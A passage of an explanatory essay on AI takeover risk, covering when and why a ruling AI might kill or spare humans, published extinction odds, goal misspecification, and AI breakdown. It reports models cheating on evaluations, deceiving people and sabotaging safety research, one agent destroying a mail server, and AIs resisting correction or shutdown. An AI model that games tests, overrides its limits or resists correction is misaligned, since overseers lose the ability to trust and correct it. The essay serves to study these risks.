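Human control of power stations, chip factories and repair work would protect people for as long as it lasted. Governments could prolong it by keeping people in some of those jobs even after robots could do them more cheaply. This policy would be hardest to maintain if everyone trusted the AI, because the extra cost would seem pointless.

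Companies could also make a desperate attack less likely by promising to store a misbehaving system instead of deleting it, as long as the system believed them.

It is less clear whether more rivals would help. Larger gaps between AIs would make war and haste less likely, but would also make it easier for one AI to rule alone. Turchin and Denkenberger's peaceful alternatives include the opposite approach, in which thousands or millions of AIs keep one another in check. But the number of pairs that could go to war grows quickly, from one pair with two AIs to 45 with ten and almost 500,000 with 1,000. Such a balance could last only if most of the AIs reliably joined forces against an attacker, and it would protect people only if enough of the AIs cared about them.

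People have their best chance against an AI that acts too soon, because it still needs them and they can still cut off its electricity. Humanity would probably survive such an attempt, though billions of people might die. If the AI waited until its own robots ran the power stations, people would lose both protections and would survive only if it didn't want to kill them.

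## Why would a ruling AI kill people, or spare them?

Suppose an AI has taken over, its own robots run the power stations, and its goals give no weight to people. Whether anyone survives then depends on whether people are in its way and on what it would lose by working around them. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects people to be in the way. If an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, he told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect".

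### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of such an AI. It has nothing against people, but it would use their cities, farmland and eventually their bodies to make more paperclips.

The conclusion depends on how extreme the goal is. The AI never has enough paperclips, it can turn almost any matter or energy into more of them, and it cares about nothing else. An AI that also disliked killing people, even slightly, might behave very differently. The example also doesn't show how often training would produce such a goal.

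The paperclip maximiser example can also mislead people into thinking that an AI would kill them for the iron in their bodies. A human body contains at most about 4 grams of iron, so all 8.2 billion people together contain at most about 33,000 tonnes. Today's steel industry makes that much steel in less than ten minutes. A paperclip maximiser would still take the iron if it could do so with little effort, but its mines and factories would probably have killed everyone long before then.

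### Matter, threats and side effects

Living things also contain energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls an old calculation, which he hadn't rechecked, that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. If it is right, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the planet gets from the Sun in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in all directions in less than a thousandth of a second. But Soares argues that an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as it got more than it used to collect it.

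Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely to kill people to use their atoms than earlier writers supposed, because it might benefit from keeping them alive. They see more danger in what it might do to the planet. It could cover the land with solar panels, or build launch sites for so many rockets that they destroyed people's habitat and spoiled the air.

A ruling AI might also kill people to stop them from building another AI. Soares thinks this would be easier than watching for secret projects forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using little energy even compared with what a human body uses. His argument is convincing for an AI with complete control, but less so just after a takeover, when the AI might not have enough guards and might still fear a rebellion.

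An AI's industrial growth could kill everyone even if the AI had no use for people's bodies and no fear of them. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If an AI's industry on Earth started at that level and doubled its power use every year, after about 13 years it would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would be roughly 50°C hotter. Christiano, replying to Soares, considers this kind of damage a more plausible cause of death than an AI surrounding the Sun with machines.

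An AI that moved its work into space, banned rival AIs and space weapons, and otherwise ignored people could still endanger them. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that its machines could shade the Earth, or its starships could expose the Earth to radioactive exhaust. Soares expects a shaded Earth to freeze. The machines would release most of the energy they captured as heat, which might keep the Earth warm, but crops can't grow without light. If people tried to destroy the machines, the AI would stop ignoring them. Even if the AI left the solar system, people who could not use advanced AI or go into space might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

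### What it would cost to spare the Earth

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. An AI that built one around the Sun could leave a gap so that light still reached the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, about 6,400 km. At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, about 150 million km, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth therefore receives

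π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of today's world economy would be about $50,000 a year, shared among everyone alive.

A gap for sunlight would be useless if the AI dismantled the Sun. *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which makes it attractive as material for computers. The AI would then have to light the Earth artificially. This would take no more power than the Earth receives now, but it would require some effort.

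The Earth's minerals may be more useful to an AI than the sunlight that falls on the planet. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that water, life and volcanoes have concentrated many otherwise rare elements into rich deposits. An AI trying to build quickly in space could lose much of its most convenient material by leaving the Earth alone. The Sun contains thousands of times as much of the elements heavier than helium as the Earth does, but they would be much harder to extract. Over a long enough period, sparing the Earth would therefore mostly just delay the AI's building.

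Delay matters to an AI that wants the whole universe, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Galaxies take billions of years to move out of reach, and a month is one part in 12 billion of a billion years. Greenblatt puts the loss well below a billionth of what the AI could eventually have. Christiano similarly estimates that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing people.

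The AI could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would need to preserve the planet. It could put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. Greenblatt guesses that the copies might take only a trillionth of its resources. These figures are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but even if preserving the Earth took a thousand times more than he thinks, it would use about a millionth of the AI's resources.

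An AI would lose much more by delaying if it were racing a rival. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An agreement to spare the Earth would remove the disadvantage, because both AIs would slow down equally. A single AI could also be impatient and care much more about this year than about distant galaxies, but it would then have less reason to spend years taking over the world.

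### Would a slight concern be enough?

An AI that does not care about people at all would not make even the smallest of these sacrifices to spare them, because it would get nothing in return. Christiano and Greenblatt therefore question whether an AI would be that indifferent.

Christiano points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on many things that matter little to them, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. It might care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and because sparing people would take so few resources, a slight preference could be enough for it to do so. For the same reason, a slight dislike of people would be dangerous.

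Even an AI that cared about people might never get round to helping them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at small tasks that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. He thinks an AI managing a vast industrial project might do better, but he doesn't rule out neglect.

MIRI's main objection is that even an AI's slight concern for people is hard to produce in the right form. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way". Human attitudes to nature show the difficulty. Some parasites lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another of the notes, suggests that people who could alter these parasites to cause less pain might do so instead of preserving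 them exactly as they are. An AI that liked people might similarly replace them with a version it liked better, which Soares would count as killing them.

In its comparison with chickens, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes how farms that wanted cheap eggs and meat kept chickens in terrible conditions and bred some with breasts so large that they can't walk. This strongly suggests that being useful doesn't guarantee a decent life, but it does little to show that being useful leads to extinction, since chickens now outnumber people.

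Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. This is persuasive if the AI has to want what people would want for themselves, and keep wanting it as it becomes more intelligent. A general reluctance to kill existing beings would require less, because the AI wouldn't need to understand a good human life or prefer humans to anything else it could create. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that people might keep some autonomy under a superintelligence simply because they were there first. Training on human writing could plausibly teach an AI this kind of reluctance. Nobody knows whether it would last, and an AI that has already seized the world has shown that it will override people's wishes when the stakes are high enough.

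### Trade, and who might be watching

People would have little to sell to a ruling AI. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars arrived and which survive mostly because some people like them. Human labour wouldn't be worth the food it requires once the AI could turn the same matter into a more productive worker.

A ruling AI might keep some people in case they became useful later. But *an appeal to ai superintelligence reasons not to preserve* argues that it wouldn't need to keep many, just as conserving sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion. An AI that reasoned this way could prevent human extinction and still let almost everyone die.

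An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep people alive because some of those aliens could care about them and give the AI something in return. Soares accepts that an AI might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this should reassure people who hope that an AI would leave them alone.

A stranger argument is that an AI might spare people in case it is in a simulation. A civilisation elsewhere could create many simulated worlds, in each of which an AI believes it has defeated its makers, and give real resources to the AIs that treat their makers kindly. An AI that had just taken over the Earth couldn't be sure that its victory was real. If it saw a one in a million chance of being in such a test, and the reward was a thousandth of the resources it would otherwise have, the expected reward would be a billionth of those resources, enough to make up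 for what it would lose by sparing people.

Christiano also thinks an AI might be kind because it reasons like many other minds across the universe and treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. Soares calls this reasoning "mumbojumbo". Even if it is sound, it would only work if both the AI and whoever was supposed to reward it accepted it. Greenblatt admits that humans or aliens elsewhere might have better uses for their resources. Outsiders could also reward an AI for harming people, to carry out a threat.

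These arguments make it hard to be certain that a ruling AI would kill everyone. But they provide very little positive evidence that it wouldn't, because no one has observed the aliens, the simulations or an AI that acted on such reasoning.

### An AI built to be cruel

A malicious AI would kill people because that was its purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a hacker who creates an AI to kill or torture everyone. This AI would be perfectly aligned in the technical sense, since its goals would exactly match its maker's.

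An AI whose goal was to kill people wouldn't spare them just because doing so would take few resources. It wouldn't let them live even in return for an extra billionth of the universe, and it would spend resources on finding the last hidden community. If its goal was torture, it would have to keep its victims alive, so humanity wouldn't go extinct, though the outcome could be worse than extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that such an AI might even change people so that they could suffer more.

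To create such a ruler, a malicious group would have to build an AI capable of taking over before anyone else did, or steal one and change its goals. Theft is more plausible, because it would let a small group skip the expensive work of building one. Either way, the group would have to give the AI a precise and lasting goal, which the leading companies don't yet know how to do reliably.

An AI might also become hostile by accident. People feature heavily in training, so it could acquire strong preferences about them that nobody intended. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. He still estimates that, if an AI took over, there would be an 8% chance of mass deaths because it wanted to harm people, and a 4% chance of extinction for the same reason.

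### Published odds

Greenblatt has published one of the few detailed estimates of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to harm people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover and holding on to power | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

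The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Altogether, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll over all cases is roughly half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt's definitions affect these numbers. In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, rather than getting it through deals with people that the AIs mostly honor. Extinction counts only if it happens within 300 years and because of the takeover. Changing someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent counts as death. But a person who agrees to become a computer copy is still considered alive, so a world with willing copies and no living human bodies would not count as extinction.

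Christiano gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, which need not mean extinction. In the same discussion, Greenblatt earlier gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone else, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to about 20%. His newer estimate for extinction is 25%, which is higher than that 20%, so the numbers are still unsettled.

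Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of mass deaths from a ruling AI's industrial expansion. Much of this estimate depends on how likely the AI is to spare people for a small reason. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small reason would be enough to protect them from the expansion. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that people would be protected, which leaves a 32% chance that they wouldn't. He lowers the 32% to 25% because the AI might care more about people than this assumes, or might not want to expand quickly.

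A commenter on his notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of any such concern at no more than 10–15%, with most of that chance coming from future dealings with aliens. At 15%, a small reason would save people in only 12% of cases, leaving an almost 90% chance of mass deaths from expansion. If three-fifths of those cases ended in extinction, as in Greenblatt's estimate, expansion alone would kill everyone more than half the time. No experiment has shown which of these guesses about a superintelligence's motives is more accurate.

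### Survival and a future worth having

People would count as survivors even if they spent the rest of their lives in a shelter while machines dismantled the planet, or lived in an alien zoo. Greenblatt stresses that people would have lost power over their future in any case, and Christiano says he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people die.

Soares hasn't thought deeply about whether a few people might survive, because he thinks the fate of the wider universe matters much more. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, he and Yudkowsky write that they value other kinds of minds as well as human ones, but expect AIs to create a future with little of what makes any mind's life worthwhile.

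Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He therefore thinks anyone who warns the public of near-certain death should have good evidence for that particular claim. Soares says his warnings are not misleading, because every plausible future he can see after an AI takeover includes something he would call death.

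Shulman is also more hopeful about how survivors might live. He thinks an AI could let them travel beyond the solar system and use advanced technology while giving up little itself. Billions of galaxies are within reach, so even a billionth of them would be at least one galaxy. But an AI might care enough about people to spare them without caring enough to share these resources. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for a star that people use as they like, and gains 1,000 for a star it uses itself. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone on Earth, but it wouldn't give people any stars to use because it gains more by using each one itself.

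## Could an AI meant to be good still end humanity?

A ruling AI could be dangerous without being indifferent or malicious, because developers who tried to make it kind might have made a mistake in its goals. Bostrom, Turchin and Denkenberger describe some mistakes that would kill everyone and others that would leave people alive but with much poorer lives.

### The smile maximiser

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the basic motive of far more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to produce than happy people. Turchin and Denkenberger call such an AI a smile maximiser and think it would probably kill everyone, because it could make smiles without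 people.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection contradictory, since an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* answers that the AI must also exclude the drawing from the things it is trying to produce, and its training examples may not determine whether it does. He illustrates this with a possibly untrue story about a program that learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well until the army tried it on new pictures, because all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the program had learned to recognise the weather.

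An AI given the goal of making people smile could be dangerous even if it understood perfectly what a human smile is. A weak AI could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well, but a powerful one could force faces into permanent smiles. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI does what people asked in a way they never wanted. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher explains Bostrom's view that adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. If the developers ruled out interfering with facial muscles, the AI could alter people's brain chemistry instead.

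An AI built to maximise smiles might freeze people's faces or alter their brains. That would be terrible, but it requires living people. The AI would cause extinction only if its goal counted smiles that don't belong to anyone, or if it replaced people with something that smiles more.

### Orders, odds and who counts

Almost any short command leaves out something important. An AI told to end all disease, for example, could follow the order literally by killing everyone who might fall ill. Turchin and Denkenberger think the gaps in short commands are part of the reason legal systems are so large.

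Another mistake is to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else. Suppose an AI sees a one in a trillion chance that people will one day create 10²⁵ suffering minds. On average that is 10 trillion suffering minds, over 1,000 times the number of people alive today, so the AI might decide to kill everyone to prevent it. A ruling AI could usually prevent the suffering less drastically, such as by banning the technology. But if it thought the possible suffering was infinite, even a minute chance of someone evading the ban could outweigh every human life. Developers could limit this danger by capping how much any outcome counts. If nothing could count as more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction, a risk below one in 1,000 could never justify killing everyone.

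A new belief could also make an ordinary goal deadly. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest an AI that came to believe in paradise might kill people to send them there. Billions of people believe in an afterlife but don't conclude this, because they also believe killing is wrong. An AI that judged actions only by their results would lack that restraint.

The AI might also have the wrong idea of who counts as human. If it cared about only one group, it might let everyone else die, which would be mass murder but not extinction as long as that group could have children. Too broad an idea could be worse. If the AI counted computer minds as people and could run 1,000 happy ones on the resources one human needs, it might replace humanity to increase the number of happy people.

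### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence to develop their values, instead of following their present orders. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". It would avoid many literal readings of orders, because people who thought carefully would not want their faces frozen into smiles.

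The calculation could still go wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that people's values might never converge, or that the AI might adopt those of one group, such as Chinese communists or liberal white men. If it looked for the values that most cultures share, one of them might be a taste for fighting. The AI might also decide that people needed protection from injury and keep them in something like a prison, with no say in their future.

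Most of these errors would diminish life without ending it, but an AI that made people permanently content could slowly cause extinction if they stopped having children. In the earlier scenario of addictive entertainment, some communities would probably reject the entertainment and keep having children. A ruling AI, however, could bring its version of happiness to every community. If its goal covered only people already alive, it might not intervene when births stopped, and humanity would die out within about a century unless the AI also stopped people ageing.

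Extinction is harder to define if the AI replaces people with computer copies. The copies might be what philosophers call "zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI might replace everyone with zombies if it had no experiences of its own, or if its creators denied that experience exists. Cities might then seem full of life even though everyone in them had died.

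Asking the copies wouldn't help, because an accurate copy would say it was conscious whether it was or not. Turchin concludes in *A Map* that an AI without experiences, or one that doesn't believe in them, can't be friendly. That is too strong, since an AI that was unsure whether copies are conscious could copy only volunteers and let everyone else keep their bodies. If the copies weren't conscious, the volunteers would have died, but humanity would survive.

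### When two kind AIs disagree

Two benevolent AIs might come into conflict and harm people who might have done well under either one alone. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI whose goal is to protect people's freedom to make moral choices and another whose goal is to build a paradise for everyone, even those who don't want it. They compare such conflicts to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

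A dispute over values can be harder to settle than a dispute over resources. Two AIs that wanted metal could divide it equally, but an AI that valued freedom could not easily let another AI force happiness on half of humanity. But both of these AIs want people to survive, so they have a strong reason to avoid a war that could kill everyone during a take-off. The danger is greater if one AI cares about people and the other cares equally about every living thing, because the second might accept human extinction to save other species.

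### Whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general explanation of why incomplete goals fail. In the paper's model, people care about several features of the world that all compete for limited resources, but they give a machine a goal that includes only some of them. If the machine reaches a final state, every feature left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce that feature further and use the resources to increase one that the goal includes.

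As a simple example, suppose human welfare is *x* times *y*, where *x* is comfort, *y* is freedom, and *x* + *y* = 100. The AI's goal includes only comfort.

| Comfort (*x*) | Freedom (*y*) | Welfare (*x* × *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that started with 20 units of comfort would make people better off until it reached an even split. Anyone judging it by its early results would think it was working well. If it carried on, it would undo those gains and then destroy the welfare people had at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. The owners cared about four things, including advertising revenue and the community's well-being. Welfare eventually fell whichever two they told the system to maximise.

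They also prove a stronger result, in which welfare eventually falls below any given level. This requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, and that at least one of the missing features can fall low enough to do serious harm. Leaving out a feature may be harmless if its lowest possible level is tolerable.

The model also assumes that the machine pursues its goal as far as it can. A reader of *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter on these failures, objects that people usually look for an answer that is good enough, and that a sensibly designed AI would do the same. This is a good reason to avoid building maximisers, but a limited goal may not be enough to make an AI safe. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips keeps checking them.

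An incomplete goal causes extinction when it leaves out human survival or something survival depends on, such as breathable air. Adding survival to the goal would protect people's lives, but the AI could still sacrifice everything else they valued. It might keep them in a shelter that sustained them with as few resources as possible.

Adding the wrong thing to a goal can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that rewarding a useful step as an end in itself, even slightly, can lead an AI to repeat that step forever. For example, an AI that earned a little credit for raising money for a hospital, and much more for opening it, might never stop raising money.

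### Cheating on measured tasks

AI companies train their models partly by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as code that passes a set of tests. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the code is good, and models often find ways to pass without doing the task.

This has become common enough to make some test scores almost meaningless. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

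Other tests found cheating in almost every leading model, but at very different rates. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. In December the security company Gray Swan published rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Opus 5.5's rate on that test was 4.1%, less than half its rate on CheatBench. The percentages depend heavily on the test, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining rates for different kinds of cheating.

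Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models pursued a visible score at the expense of hidden safety aims in simple game worlds, without any training on those games. It concludes that this results from having capable models pursue imperfect measures, whatever the details of their training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, calls cheating a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training tasks in which the answer has leaked. He gave models difficult coding problems with no answer to find, and nearly all the models looked for one anyway. The large differences between companies' models suggest that training matters a great deal, so developers can probably reduce the problem.

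In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepts that the result is less certain because models may know when they are being tested. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to hide them.

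Cheating on a test shows that developers can reward a model for one thing and get another, even with tasks much simpler than looking after humanity. It is very far from killing everyone, and it isn't evidence that a model has a lasting goal, but learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat at programming also began to deceive people about its aims and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour.

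### Knowing what people meant

Language models make Hibbard's objection stronger than it was in 2006. They understand that someone who asks for smiles wants happy people, just as GPT-4o understood that someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't want more tumours. Another reader of Grace's guide argued that anyone who can specify "make 10 paperclips" should also be able to specify that the AI must not kill people or disrupt the world while doing it. If an AI understands the whole request, developers don't have to list every exception.

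In Grace's summary, Bostrom answers that the AI would know what its makers meant but would still have the goal they gave it. Similarly, a tax lawyer may understand exactly what a law was for and use that knowledge to get around it.

Tests of current models show the same gap. The UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 hacking tests each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein. The model found another agent's results, wrote that it shouldn't look at or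 copy them, and opened the file a second later.

But understanding does seem to affect behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Without any instruction about cheating, they tried to cheat on 33% of tasks. A general instruction not to cheat reduced this to 18.6%, and a sterner one that listed the forbidden behaviour reduced it to 8.5%. The models solved at least as many challenges as before. Telling a model clearly what people want can therefore change what it does, though not yet reliably.

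The crude smile maximiser now looks unlikely because developers can try to train an AI to act on its own understanding of what people want, which wasn't possible with the simple programs of 2001. The remaining danger is that training teaches the AI to produce whatever its judges approve of. That would usually match what people want, but the two could differ once the AI was able to deceive or change the judges.

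### Could people correct the mistake?

AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people switch it off or change its goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. A corrigible AI would value a change to its goals as people do, or at least be indifferent to it, so its makers could later add what they left out.

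Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated correction can work in their model. People give the AI a goal that covers what matters most at that moment, watch the results and then change the goal. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. In the example of comfort and freedom, suppose the AI adds five units of comfort between one check and the next. People would see welfare fall by only 1%, from 2,500 to 2,475, and could stop the AI. If it added 80 units before the first check, freedom would already be gone.

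Correction would therefore remove much of the danger from well-meant mistakes, as long as the mistakes were gradual and people could recognise them. It would not help if an error killed everyone at once, or if the AI had altered people's brains so that they were happy with the result. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's agreement would help define happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI could manufacture the agreement too.

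After a takeover, people could correct the AI only if it let them. A ruling AI might hold regular votes and change its goals according to the results. But an AI that aimed to maximise smiles would expect fewer smiles if people changed its goal, so it would refuse to let them, even if it fully understood their reasons.

Developers would have to make the AI willing to accept correction before it gained power, and that willingness would have to last as it became more intelligent. An AI that was truly willing to be corrected would also have a reason not to take over, because a takeover would remove people's ability to overrule it. The benevolent AI most likely to take over may therefore be one that cares about people but trusts its own judgement more than theirs, and it would be the hardest to persuade that it had made a mistake.

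## What if a ruling AI breaks down or stops?

A ruling AI that looked after people well could still break down. Turchin and Denkenberger put this danger at the end of their timeline, and few other writers discuss it. They think an AI is unlikely to halt at that stage, but that the more advanced it is, the more damage a halt would do.

### Depending on a ruling AI

A ruling AI's halt is most dangerous if the AI cares for people, because they may rely on it for everything. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that every system the AI controlled would stop too, which might include critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs. If the AI were dismantling the planet, a halt would leave people better off.

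Subsistence farmers could survive the loss of the world's computers today, but after several generations under a ruling AI there might be none left. If only one person in a million could live without the AI's help, about 8,200 people would survive if it stopped. By Rodriguez's rough guess, so few people would probably die out. Losing the AI could therefore cause extinction only if almost nobody still had the land and skills to live independently, or if everyone needed an implant to stay alive.

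A faulty AI might also destroy something people need while trying to do something else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a small example in which an AI agent wrecked its own mail server to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. The agent didn't account for its owner losing the use of the server too.

Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be even worse if the AI's robots kept running without it. Military drones could start wars, and machines that copy themselves could spread out of control or evolve into something hostile. The AI could reduce this risk by making its machines stop when they lost contact with it. But some machines, such as water pumps, should keep running, so the AI would have to decide in advance which ones to exempt.

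### Faults, bad updates and rebellious copies

Damaged hardware is the simplest cause of a breakdown. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a decaying atom that flips one bit in the description of the AI's goal. Ordinary engineering protects well against this. The AI could store three copies of its goal and correct any copy that disagreed with the other two. If each copy had a one in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, and the faults were independent, the chance of two or more being damaged between checks would be about three in a million.

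Extra copies are less useful against bugs, because copies of the same program share its mistakes. An AI that rewrites itself may add new bugs with each version, and its first programmers may have left others that appear only much later. Testing can't find them all. A system with just 100 on/off settings has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI would design a "safe mode" from which it could recover. They also suggest a less centralised design, like the internet's, though its parts might then fight one another.

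Parts of a single AI could also come into conflict. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a rule that copied itself brought down Eurisko, a self-improving program of the early 1980s. An AI spread across the galaxy would have particular trouble keeping control, because an order could take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. An AI might also build a successor, test it and decide to delete it. If the successor resisted, the AI would face the same problem its own developers once faced. Turchin and Denkenberger also list a virus-like message from a more intelligent alien AI as a possible cause of failure, though there is no evidence for this.

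A ruling AI would have less reason than a young one to take risks with its own code. It would have no rivals on Earth, so it could test an update for years or stop improving. This supports Turchin and Denkenberger's view, but even a small annual risk accumulates. A one in 10,000 annual chance of a fatal breakdown comes to about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. A late halt would stay unlikely only if the AI kept making itself more reliable.

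### Can anyone predict a halt?

Turchin and Denkenberger also use Alan Turing's theorem that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The program would run forever if it was predicted to stop and stop if it was predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

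Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, which goes further than Turing's theorem. Turing proved that no single method works for every program, but many programs are easy to predict, such as one that counts to ten and stops. An AI could also be designed so that its essential parts were predictable, even if its most creative thinking wasn't.

People may not need to predict whether an AI will halt, because a second computer could restart it if it hadn't responded for a minute. Language models stop after every answer, and ordinary software starts them again for the next one. Turing's theorem therefore gives almost no reason to expect a fatal halt.

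A related result is more relevant to slow decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every genuine improvement to an AI and reject everything else. The proof uses an update that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A reliable test is possible if it measures only what a program does within a time limit and considers a fixed number of updates. An update that tried to run the whole test on itself would then run out of time.

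But a test with a time limit can miss damage that appears only later. In an example adapted from Moser and colleagues, an AI can solve 100 tasks, but so slowly that it scores zero on a test with a short time limit. Each update lets it solve one task quickly but makes it unable to solve another. After 50 updates, its score has risen to 50, but it can solve only 50 tasks. Every update has passed the test, and nobody has tried to cheat. The AI would notice the loss if it occasionally repeated the test with a longer time limit.

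### Trusting a successor

An AI that plans to modify itself thousands of times has to be very sure of each change. If each change had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the AI's goals, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 changes would ruin them. For this reason, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that use mathematical proof, which adds no new risk at each step if the starting assumptions are true.

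Their AIs face a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them. Instead, it needs to prove that any action the successor can prove safe is in fact safe.

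The logician Martin Löb showed why this fails if both AIs use the same system of proof. Write □*X* for "the system can prove *X*". Löb's theorem is

if the system proves (□*X* → *X*), then it proves *X*

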